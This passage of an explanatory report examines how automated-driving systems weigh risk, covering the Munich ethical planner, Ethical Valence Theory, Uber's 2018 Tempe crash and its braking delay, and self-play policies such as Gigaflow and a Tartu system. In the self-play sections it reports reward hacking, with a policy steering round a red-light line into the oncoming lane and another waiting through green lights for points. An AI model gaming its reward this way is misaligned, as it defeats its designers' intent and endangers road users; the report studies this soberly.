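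H = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)]

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with Δv. H is the probability of an injury rated serious or worse on a standard medical scale. The term c_area adjusts for which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

The risk from a collision changes along the path, so the planner takes the highest value:

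R = maximum of (p × H) over the path

It does not add up the risks at successive moments, because the chances of hitting the same person at each moment are not independent.

**It checks the risks against a limit.** The planner sorts the paths into four validity levels and considers only those in the highest level available. One test is whether a path stays within the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner still has to pick one, so the limit is a soft constraint in Gerdes and Thornton's sense. For this check, the planner combines the car's own risks from different road users as 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂), with another factor in the product for each additional road user.

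**It calculates a cost.** For valid paths, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and mobility. If no valid path exists, it considers only risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

The preprint prints J_B again in place of J_R, but this is a misprint, since the first and last terms would then cancel out.

| Principle | Formula | Effect |
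|---|---|---|
| Total risk (Bayes) | J_B = sum of all risks ÷ number of road users | Lowers the average risk |
| Equality | J_E = sum of the differences in risk between every two road users ÷ number of pairs | Spreads risk evenly |
| Worst case (maximin) | J_M = (largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1 | Avoids the most severe possible harm, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | J_R = sum of r × R for each road user, with r from 0 to just under 1 | Gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to cause it |

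A road user gets a higher r for breaking traffic rules, driving a heavy vehicle, or having had more room to avoid the collision, as when one car rear-ends another. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in the knowledge that an automated car will stop. They keep r below 1 so that the planner never completely ignores anyone.

The printed formula for responsibility does not guarantee this, because J_B divides each risk by the number of road users and J_R does not. With three road users, the risk to anyone with an r above one-third would count negatively in the two terms combined, and the planner would score better by putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly want to prevent this, so J_R presumably needs the same division.

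**It chooses the cheapest path**, and the cycle repeats.

### Two paths and three road users

In an invented example, a self-driving car passes a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Path A stays close to the cyclist, and path B moves out towards the oncoming car. Hitting the cyclist would cause a harm of 0.6 to the cyclist and almost none to the self-driving car's passenger. Hitting the oncoming car would cause a harm of 0.4 to the people in each car. Path A has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist and no chance of hitting the oncoming car. Path B has a 0.017 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist and a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting the oncoming car. The table gives the risks in units of 1 in 10,000.

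| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 6 | 1 |
| Risk to the self-driving car's passenger | 0 | 4 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 4 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 2 | 3 |
| Average difference in risk (J_E) | 4 | 2 |
| Sum with equal weights | 6 | 5 |

With equal weights, the planner chooses path B because it spreads the risk more evenly, even though its total risk is higher. If the designers gave total risk more than twice the weight of equality, the planner would choose path A. The worst-case principle does not affect the choice, since the largest possible harm is 0.6 on both paths. The cyclist is six times as likely to suffer that harm on path A, but the principle does not account for likelihood.

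Responsibility can also change which path the planner chooses. If the cyclist has broken a rule and J_R includes the missing division, an r above 0.6 gives path A the lower total, so the car passes closer to the cyclist.

Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. If path B removed all chance of hitting the cyclist, its largest harm would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. With γ at 1, the 0.2 difference would be more than 300 times the largest risk in the table, so the worst case would decide the choice of path. Raising γ shrinks the term, but at γ = 10 a harm of 0.6 still adds 0.006, ten times the cyclist's risk on path A. The exponent therefore determines how much very unlikely disasters count in the planner's choice.

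### Who carried the risk in the Munich simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to the self-driving car, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. The ethical planner used equal weights. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

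Most risks were close to zero, so the analysis focuses on the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed the self-driving car to a similar risk as the selfish planner did, but greatly reduced the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a collision hurts them more.

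The simulated crashes support this less clearly, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the similarity to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The evidence for a fairer distribution therefore comes mostly from risks that the planner's own model calculated. If that model underestimates a danger to cyclists, the same error will affect both the planner's decisions and the test results.

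### Are Munich's weights consistent?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to social consensus, and they acknowledge that countries, cultures or even individuals may choose differently. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), derives the weights from a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment.

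Setting the weights by survey gives them a public basis but leaves nobody accountable for a crash. Owners could choose the weights instead, but Geisslinger cites research showing that people prefer cars that put their own safety first, even though they agree a car should minimise total risk. An owner who acted on that preference would raise the risk to cyclists, who had no say in the setting.

Even with fixed weights, the trade-off between risk and time can also change with the number of road users the planner detects. Suppose that only the cyclist is at risk, by 6 in 10,000. If the planner detects three road users, the total-risk and equality terms add up to 6 units. If it detects twelve and the other eleven are in no danger, they add up to 1.5. Leaving aside the worst case and the risk limit, the planner would then accept four times as much risk to the cyclist for the same saving in time.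 Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users to keep the range of costs the same in a crowd, but this makes the car less protective of each person in the crowd.

The planner contains no monetary values, but its weights still imply a price for injury. With three road users and equal weights, a 1-in-10,000 risk to the cyclist alone counts as one unit. If the designers counted each second of delay as one unit too, a serious injury would count as much as 10,000 seconds of delay, or about $56 if time is valued at $20 an hour. The official American scale values a serious injury at about $1.5 million. To match it, the designers would have to reduce the weight on delay by a factor of about 27,000.

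The planner also ranks harms, although Geisslinger and colleagues say they do not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. H measures only the chance of crossing the threshold for serious injury. Two crashes with the same chance of crossing it get the same H, even if one is much more likely to kill.

The planner is only partly hard-coded. People choose the weights, but the harm curve comes from crash data and the predictions come from a trained neural network. An outsider can read the curve's few coefficients, but the network is much harder to inspect. Retraining either on new data could change how closely the car passes a cyclist, even if every ethical weight stayed the same. Researchers can also use such risk terms as a reward for training a policy.

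### Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rival method called Ethical Valence Theory. Each road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, which is stronger if the likely injury is worse. Each road user also has a valence, a rank for how socially acceptable it is to protect that person. A moral profile determines how the car settles conflicts between its passengers and everyone else.

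Under the theory, the car protects one party at a time, depending on rank and on whether an injury would be severe, whereas the Munich planner adds up everyone's risk. In one possible ranking, young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young car passengers, old car passengers, adult pedestrians and adult car passengers. German guidelines forbid weighing people by age, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their method discriminates between road users. They present the rankings and profiles as illustrations, not recommendations.

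The tests use two profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the highest-ranked road user unless the car's passengers face a severe risk, in which case it protects the passengers. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless a higher-ranked person faces a severe risk. For a pedestrian, a severe risk starts at a change in speed of 6.94 m/s, or 25 km/h.

In their worked dilemma, the car must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall:

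| Moral profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every option causes severe harm, so each profile switches to protecting the other side. The altruistic car runs over the child, and the egoistic car sacrifices its passengers. In the worst crashes, an owner who chose a profile by its name would get the opposite of what they expected. The rules are easy to read, but a small change in speed near a threshold can reverse the decision, whereas changing a risk in the Munich sum shifts the total gradually.

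The theory also has little bearing on the ordinary trade-off between risk and time, because it applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. The rest of the time, a conventional planner controls the car according to performance and efficiency, including how fast it passes a parked bus.

### Counting risk from every side

In February 2026, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues returned to everyday driving with a broader definition of ethics in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They argue that a planner should consider the costs and benefits of its actions for all road users, and that the same manoeuvre can carry a different risk for each. A collision between a small car and a truck does more harm to the small car. A driver may also be unable to predict a car approaching through the blind spot, even if that car's planner rates the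 manoeuvre as safe.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for ignoring both differences. They are right that it does not estimate how well others can predict the car, but their other criticism is too strong, because the Munich formulas give a pedestrian and a car different harms in the same collision. They also cite a 2023 comment by Kirchmair and Paulo, who objected that the Munich group had taken some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. The cyclist example shows such a conflict between total risk and equality.

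The new planner can minimise three kinds of risk:

egoistic cost = w_R × average risk to the self-driving car from each other road user

altruistic cost = w_R × average risk to each other road user from the self-driving car

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) ÷ 2

It adds the chosen cost to penalties for leaving the intended route or speed, and counts risks over a short prediction period. The researchers ran it in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 based on recordings from an American highway. They varied how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move.

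The collective setting raised the self-driving car's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the egoistic setting, and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The purely altruistic setting gave the worst overall result, because it exposed the self-driving car to much more danger without consistently protecting others much better.

At the T-junctions, the collective car travelled only about 1 per cent less far than the egoistic car in the same period, while the altruistic car travelled up to 11 per cent less far. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict it well. When they could not, it slowed down and merged behind the second vehicle. This consistency differs from what a single value of life would give, because the gap the car accepts depends partly on what other drivers can foresee.

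The results are limited because the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The percentages measure a calculated risk cost and do not count injuries. Part of that cost reflects how unpredictable the car seems to others, so a planner might give up some progress to avoid alarming a driver who was unlikely to be hit. The researchers chose the weight w_R, which determines how much progress the planner will give up.

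## Uber's 2018 crash and the trade-off in its braking settings

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

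Uber's software had settings for when the car could brake hard, which traded the risk of hitting someone against the risk of braking unnecessarily. Unlike the Stanford and Munich planners, it had no weights that anyone described as ethical. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account of the braking settings.

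### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 m) away. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its classification and earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
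| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown its direction. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the planner received a series of apparently new objects that were either standing still or moving along the next lane like traffic. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

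At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner produced a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that path no longer worked, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as needing a deceleration above 7 m/s², or one that increased faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk), to avoid a collision.

In an emergency, the planner held back braking for one second, a practice Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not warn them when the second began.

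If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

When the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, the alert sounded and the planner called for a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up only about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

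### Why Uber delayed the braking

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that does not exist. Braking hard for a false alarm is uncomfortable for passengers and gives the driver behind little time to react. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Those 25 crashes are consistent with Uber's concern, but the NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking.

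The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Fortune (2018), Uber's stated reason in the board's preliminary report was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives technical reasons instead: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

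After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms at its new top testing speed of 25 mph. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that Uber changed other parts of the system at the same time, so this result does not prove that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

### How a threshold implies a value

When the software detects a possible pedestrian, the car can make two mistakes. It can brake for nothing, at a cost F, or it can fail to brake for a real person, at a cost M. Let p be the probability that the pedestrian is real. If braking would prevent the collision, it is the right choice when

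p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means that p must be above the threshold

p* = F ÷ (F + M)

In an invented example, a needless hard stop has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a rear-end crash that costs $50,000 on average, so F is $500. A pedestrian hit at full speed has a 35 per cent chance of dying. At the official American value of $14.2 million per statistical life, M is about $5 million, leaving out non-fatal injuries. The threshold is then $500 ÷ $5,000,500, so the car should brake whenever the chance that a pedestrian is really there is above about 1 in 10,000.

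The calculation also works backwards. Anyone who knows the threshold can find the ratio between the two costs:

M ÷ F = (1 − p*) ÷ p*

| Threshold for braking | Hitting a pedestrian counts as much as | Implied cost of hitting a pedestrian, if F is $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 needless stops | $5 million |
| 1% | 99 needless stops | $49,500 |
| 20% | 4 needless stops | $2,000 |
| 50% | 1 needless stop | $500 |

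With these costs, setting the threshold at 20 per cent would imply a value of life of only about $5,700. An engineer might still consider that setting cautious, because the car would brake even when the alarm was probably false.

The engineer could not simply lower the threshold to 0.01 per cent, because a car with poor sensors might then stop so often that nobody could use it. Better perception and a milder response would both help. If easing off the accelerator costs five cents in time and comfort, and prevents a fifth of the expected harm when the pedestrian is real, a reduction worth $1 million, the car should ease off whenever the chance of a real pedestrian is above 1 in 20 million. Uber's software tracked a confusing object for more than four seconds, during which the car slowed only slightly, for a right turn it had already planned.

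A delay is a similar trade, because waiting lets some false alarms clear up but leaves less time to brake for a real person. If D is the extra expected harm to a real pedestrian from waiting, and every false alarm clears up within the second, waiting is right when

(1 − p) × F > p × D

Suppose that waiting a second adds $2.5 million of expected harm when an alarm is real. The delay is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 5,000 alarms are real. But Uber was relying on the operator to step in. If operators prevented that extra harm in 99 per cent of real emergencies, the expected harm from waiting would fall to $25,000, and the delay would be worthwhile if fewer than 1 in 51 alarms were real.

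The NTSB found that the operator in Tempe was looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. If operators missed 34 per cent of emergencies, D would be $850,000 and the break-even point about 1 in 1,700. A one-second delay that is sensible with an attentive operator could therefore be reckless if the operator is distracted.

A fixed delay is also generally more dangerous on a faster road, because the car travels farther during it. In one second, a car covers about 11 metres at 25 mph and 20 metres at 45 mph.

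Uber's rule against braking to soften a collision also contained a hidden value. It treated hitting someone at 20 mph as no better than hitting them at 39 mph, much as Google's table gave every pedestrian collision the same magnitude. The rule also worked badly with the one-second delay. An emergency already required more braking than the planner allowed, and waiting another second would normally make the collision even harder to avoid. Unless the hazard moved away, the car would usually just slow gently as it approached.

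Regulations can influence thresholds that they don't mention. California requires companies to report each year how often their test cars disengage, or pass control from the software to a person. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a company could improve its figures by raising the threshold at which its software disengages, which might make the car more dangerous.

Investigators could at least read Uber's one-second delay, which they could not have done if a trained policy had learned the same hesitation.

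### How much the delay mattered

The delay was one of several reasons the car did not stop. Even without it, the limit on jerk would have prevented full braking. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to build up to a deceleration of 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds left.

Based on the recorded speeds, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been roughly 20 to 25 mph, which is much less likely to kill.

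Volvo's simulations suggest that its standard emergency system could have done better still. Volvo modelled 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

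Better perception would have prevented the emergency. Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to avoid her. Uber was testing its own repair, but the result fits the crash timeline, in which the software failed to recognise the danger for 4.4 seconds and then suppressed its response for one second.

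An attentive operator could probably also have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The case therefore cannot show whether the delay did more harm than good across Uber's fleet. That would require counting the real and false alarms and recording what happened after each.

### Who answered for the setting

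The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

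Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. These decisions made it less likely that someone would step in, which made a one-second delay more dangerous.

The board accepted that a brief delay before braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but found that setting the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk to the public. Its only formal recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a safety management system. It did not ask the company to show how it had weighed false alarms against missed pedestrians.

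Visual Expert criticises the board for leaving the driving system's faults out of the contributing factors, and points out that the delay was "a feature, not a bug". The criticism is fair to the official list of causes, whose closest reference to the braking settings is "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", but it overlooks the board's separate finding on emergency braking.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its report in a lawsuit for damages. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, considered whether to charge Uber because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office did not explain its reasons.

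Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Herzberg's husband and daughter reached a confidential settlement with Uber within two weeks of her death. The company resumed tests in Pittsburgh in December 2018 and sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, two years later.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. Neither Vasquez nor Uber went to trial, so nobody at the company had to explain to a jury why the car waited one second before braking.

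## Driving policies that teach themselves in simulation

Uber's engineers wrote the one-second delay into their software, but a car can also learn when to hesitate by practising in a simulator. In self-play, the method computers used to master Go and chess, copies of the same learning policy control every road user in the simulation. At first the copies drive at random and crash constantly. As the policy improves, so do the drivers it practises against.

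Self-play needs no recordings of human drivers, but people still write the reward, including the penalty for a collision, so the car's risk tolerance is less self-taught than it may appear. Recent experiments show that a trained car's behaviour can follow these reward values only loosely.

### Gigaflow's cautious and reckless drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large example, a policy trained in a simulator called Gigaflow. The team worked at Apple, according to *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues). The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Its training used no human driving data.

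Each simulated town holds up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to trucks. The policy receives the positions and speeds of those nearby, so it does not have to recognise anything in camera images. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 combinations of steering and acceleration commands. Its reward has nine terms. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point, while leaving the road, running a red light and accelerating uncomfortably all lose points. A collision costs

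collision penalty = a + 0.1v

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and a is a weight between 0 and 3.

At the start of every run, the simulator draws a new value of a at random for each road user, along with random weights for most of the other terms. Each driver receives its own reward weights as an input but cannot see anyone else's. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), a collision takes 4 points from the most cautious driver, equal to the reward for four waypoints, and only 1 point from the most reckless. A single neural network learns to drive in both styles and every style between them.

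The mixture of drivers makes the policy more robust, because a driver that cannot tell whether an oncoming car is reckless has to leave room for it. For the same reason, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made up to 5 per cent of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random.

The reward weights remain as settings in the finished policy, so an engineer can adjust how the car drives without retraining it. Lowering the red-light weight, for example, makes the car more likely to run red lights. Gigaflow therefore has a readable number for collisions, as a hard-coded planner does, but its network has only learned to associate that number with a way of driving and does not calculate with it.

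That association may be weak. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the policy in recorded traffic scenes with 200 random combinations of settings, and looked for the settings that best explained the differences in the car's path. The top six covered things like lane position, comfort and how close the car had to come to a waypoint, but did not include the collision weight. The reason may be that a car in ordinary traffic rarely has anything to gain by risking a crash.

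Discounting future rewards can also weaken a penalty. Gigaflow discounts rewards by 0.1 per cent for each 0.3-second step. Suppose a car at a red light has an expected reward of 4 points from the rest of its trip. Waiting 10 seconds lowers the present value of that reward by 0.13 points, and waiting a minute lowers it by 0.73. With a red-light penalty of 0.5, the car scores higher by waiting if the light will change in 10 seconds, but by driving through if it will take a minute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting red lights in training to 10 seconds, and found that the policy then waited at longer ones too. How long the car will wait therefore depends on the timing of simulated traffic lights as well as on the penalty.

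### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. CARLA stages hazards along a route, and the other two start from recordings of real traffic.

| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best earlier system in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Driving score out of 100 | 92 | 83 |
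| nuPlan (Val14) | Driving score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Share of scenarios with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

The team reviewed all 187 of the Waymax collisions and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the designers chose to weigh collisions, traffic violations and progress against one another. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress.

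In a separate simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes, but the simulated cars had much easier conditions. Every car ran the same policy, with its collision weight set to the maximum of 3 so that it would drive carefully. The researchers also removed random disturbances to the controls, let the policy make 15 decisions a second, and gave it vehicle dimensions padded by 10 cm on every side.

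How much self-play contributes is also uncertain. *DriveZero* (2026) compares two versions of a trained policy. One learned by controlling a single car among recorded and rule-following traffic, and the other also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Their average scores were about the same.

### What a collision costs in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe their attempt to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They hope eventually to use it in a real car there. They trained their policies on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each simulated area had 32 vehicles, as well as pedestrians who crossed the road along fixed paths.

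| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v), with C between 0 and 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | The same formula, with a separate C |
| Crossing the line at a red light | Between 0 and −1 |
| Accelerating or braking harder than 3 m/s² | Between 0 and −0.01 for each tenth of a second |

Smaller rewards encourage the car to keep moving and stay in its lane. As in Gigaflow, each car gets random reward weights and can't see those of other cars.

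At 10 m/s and C = 1, the penalty for a collision is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. The waypoints are about five seconds apart on average, so the penalty cancels about 40 seconds of progress. At C = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint. At C = 0 there is no penalty, whereas Gigaflow's most reckless driver is still penalized for its speed.

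A collision with C at 0.5 or more also ends the car's run, so the car loses all its future rewards. At 10 m/s, raising C from 0.49 to 0.5 increases the direct penalty only from 0.98 to 1 point, but a car with six waypoints ahead also loses the 1.5 points it would have earned for reaching them, ignoring discounting. The total loss from a crash therefore jumps when C reaches 0.5, and the size of the jump depends on how much of the trip is left.

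Some simulated drivers lose fewer points by crashing than by braking. Braking to a stop from 10 m/s at the maximum rate of 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds. With the highest comfort penalty, this loses the driver 0.25 points, while a collision at C = 0.1 loses 0.2. Sisask and colleagues wanted the policy to practice with such drivers in the simulation, but set every weight to its maximum when they tested it.

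### Reward weights as hidden exchange rates

Like a cost function, a reward that covers both collisions and progress contains a hidden exchange rate between them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a test that reveals it. They compare a safe trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. The test finds the probability of a safe trip, p, at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

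value of staying parked = p × value of a safe trip + (1 − p) × value of a crash

This example applies the test to the Tartu reward at 10 m/s, leaving out the smaller terms. A trip of eight waypoints covers about 400 metres and earns 2 points if it is safe. Staying parked earns nothing. With C = 1, a crash halfway leaves the car with 1 − 2 = −1 point, so driving breaks even with staying parked when p, the chance of a safe trip, is one-third. That corresponds to one collision for every 400 metres driven. With C = 0.1, the crash trip earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points, so even a car that is certain to crash scores better by driving than by staying parked.

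Knox and colleagues found similar problems in the rewards used by nine earlier research projects. Seven scored crashing higher than staying parked. Even the strictest would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the estimated rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

The Tartu exchange rate is just as extreme when expressed in money. At $20 an hour, 40 seconds is worth 22 cents, which is the direct price of the most heavily penalised collision at 10 m/s. Doubling the speed to 20 m/s quadruples the car's kinetic energy but increases the penalty by only half.

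A car trained on this reward will not necessarily crash every 400 metres, because avoiding a crash usually delays it by much less than 40 seconds. If braking delays the car by two seconds, then by the direct penalty alone it should brake whenever the chance of a crash is above 5 per cent, which is enough to make it stop for a vehicle directly ahead. The low penalty matters more when a danger is serious but unlikely, such as a pedestrian hidden by a parked bus. At the official American value of a statistical life, saving two seconds would justify an added chance of death of only about 0.8 in a billion.

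If the penalty for crashing is high from the start, a policy that still crashes constantly may learn to stand still, because that earns the most points, and make no further progress. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also propose measuring rewards in money, which would let a designer use an official value of life.

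Designers have mostly tuned the weights by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked how the rewards in published papers had been designed and received answers about eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had adjusted the rewards until the car drove satisfactorily. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), safety standards such as ISO 26262 contain no definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward. Nobody outside the project has endorsed a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), whereas an engineer who puts an official value of life into a planner can cite the government that published it.

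### Pedestrians, stop lines and red lights

The Tartu reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians. Sisask and colleagues placed a person waiting beside a crosswalk in 64 simulated scenes, and the car stopped in 39 per cent of them. When they made the pedestrian walk across, the car yielded in some form in 85 per cent of the scenes. It stopped before the crosswalk in only 14 per cent and drove over it behind the person in 71 per cent. In the other 15 per cent, it crossed in front of them.

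Passing behind a pedestrian is enough to avoid a collision. Training also gave the policy little incentive to learn courtesy, because the pedestrians followed fixed paths whatever the cars did.

The policy apparently ignored stop lines, which also carried no penalty. The researchers left the penalty out because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, and they did not want cars to stop for no reason. In 63 scenes, they put two vehicles on course to collide at a junction or roundabout, with a stop line in front of the one on the side road. The vehicles never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the one on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed how it yielded in only one scene. The copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other without following the rule that a human driver on the main road would rely on.

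The red-light penalty produced a worse result. In the simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points only if it crosses that line. To avoid the penalty, the policy sometimes steered into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the red light. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the software is at fault, when it is correctly maximising a flawed reward.

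Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 16 per cent were due to reward hacking. Most of the others occurred because CARLA and the Tartu simulator define a violation differently.

Gigaflow's policy very rarely ran red lights in the same tests, although its red-light penalty was almost identical, so nobody could have predicted the difference by comparing the penalties. Sisask and colleagues do not explain it. Scale may have contributed, since their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, and the one with the hacking problem had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's. Charraut and colleagues have since matched Gigaflow's benchmark results with open-source code, so the Tartu failures are probably not inherent in self-play.

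Another policy learned to sometimes wait when the light turned green (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025, *CaRL*). It was trained with a popular reward that gave the car points for standing still at a red light, so waiting through the green let it collect more points at the next red.

Their alternative mainly rewards the percentage of the route completed. Minor violations reduce this reward, and a collision ends the run and deducts one point. The loophole disappears because a car can complete its route only once. However, the total penalty for a crash falls as the trip goes on. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes with 90 per cent of the route left loses 91 points, while one that crashes with 5 per cent left loses 6. A car that maximised this reward perfectly would accept more risk near its destination, an inconsistency that a fixed value of life is meant to prevent.

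Sisask and colleagues propose either adding more penalties, such as one for driving past a waiting pedestrian, or combining self-play with examples of human driving. Developers can also put fixed limits around a trained policy, as the company Plus does in its self-driving trucks.

### Does a higher penalty make a safer driver?

Because the weights were random, Sisask and colleagues could check whether cars with higher penalties were more careful. Of the collisions they recorded in the last tenth of training, 49 per cent involved at least one car with a C below 0.1, and 8 per cent involved two. Since C is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of each kind of pair on the road can be calculated, and comparing it with that kind's share of collisions gives a relative crash rate.

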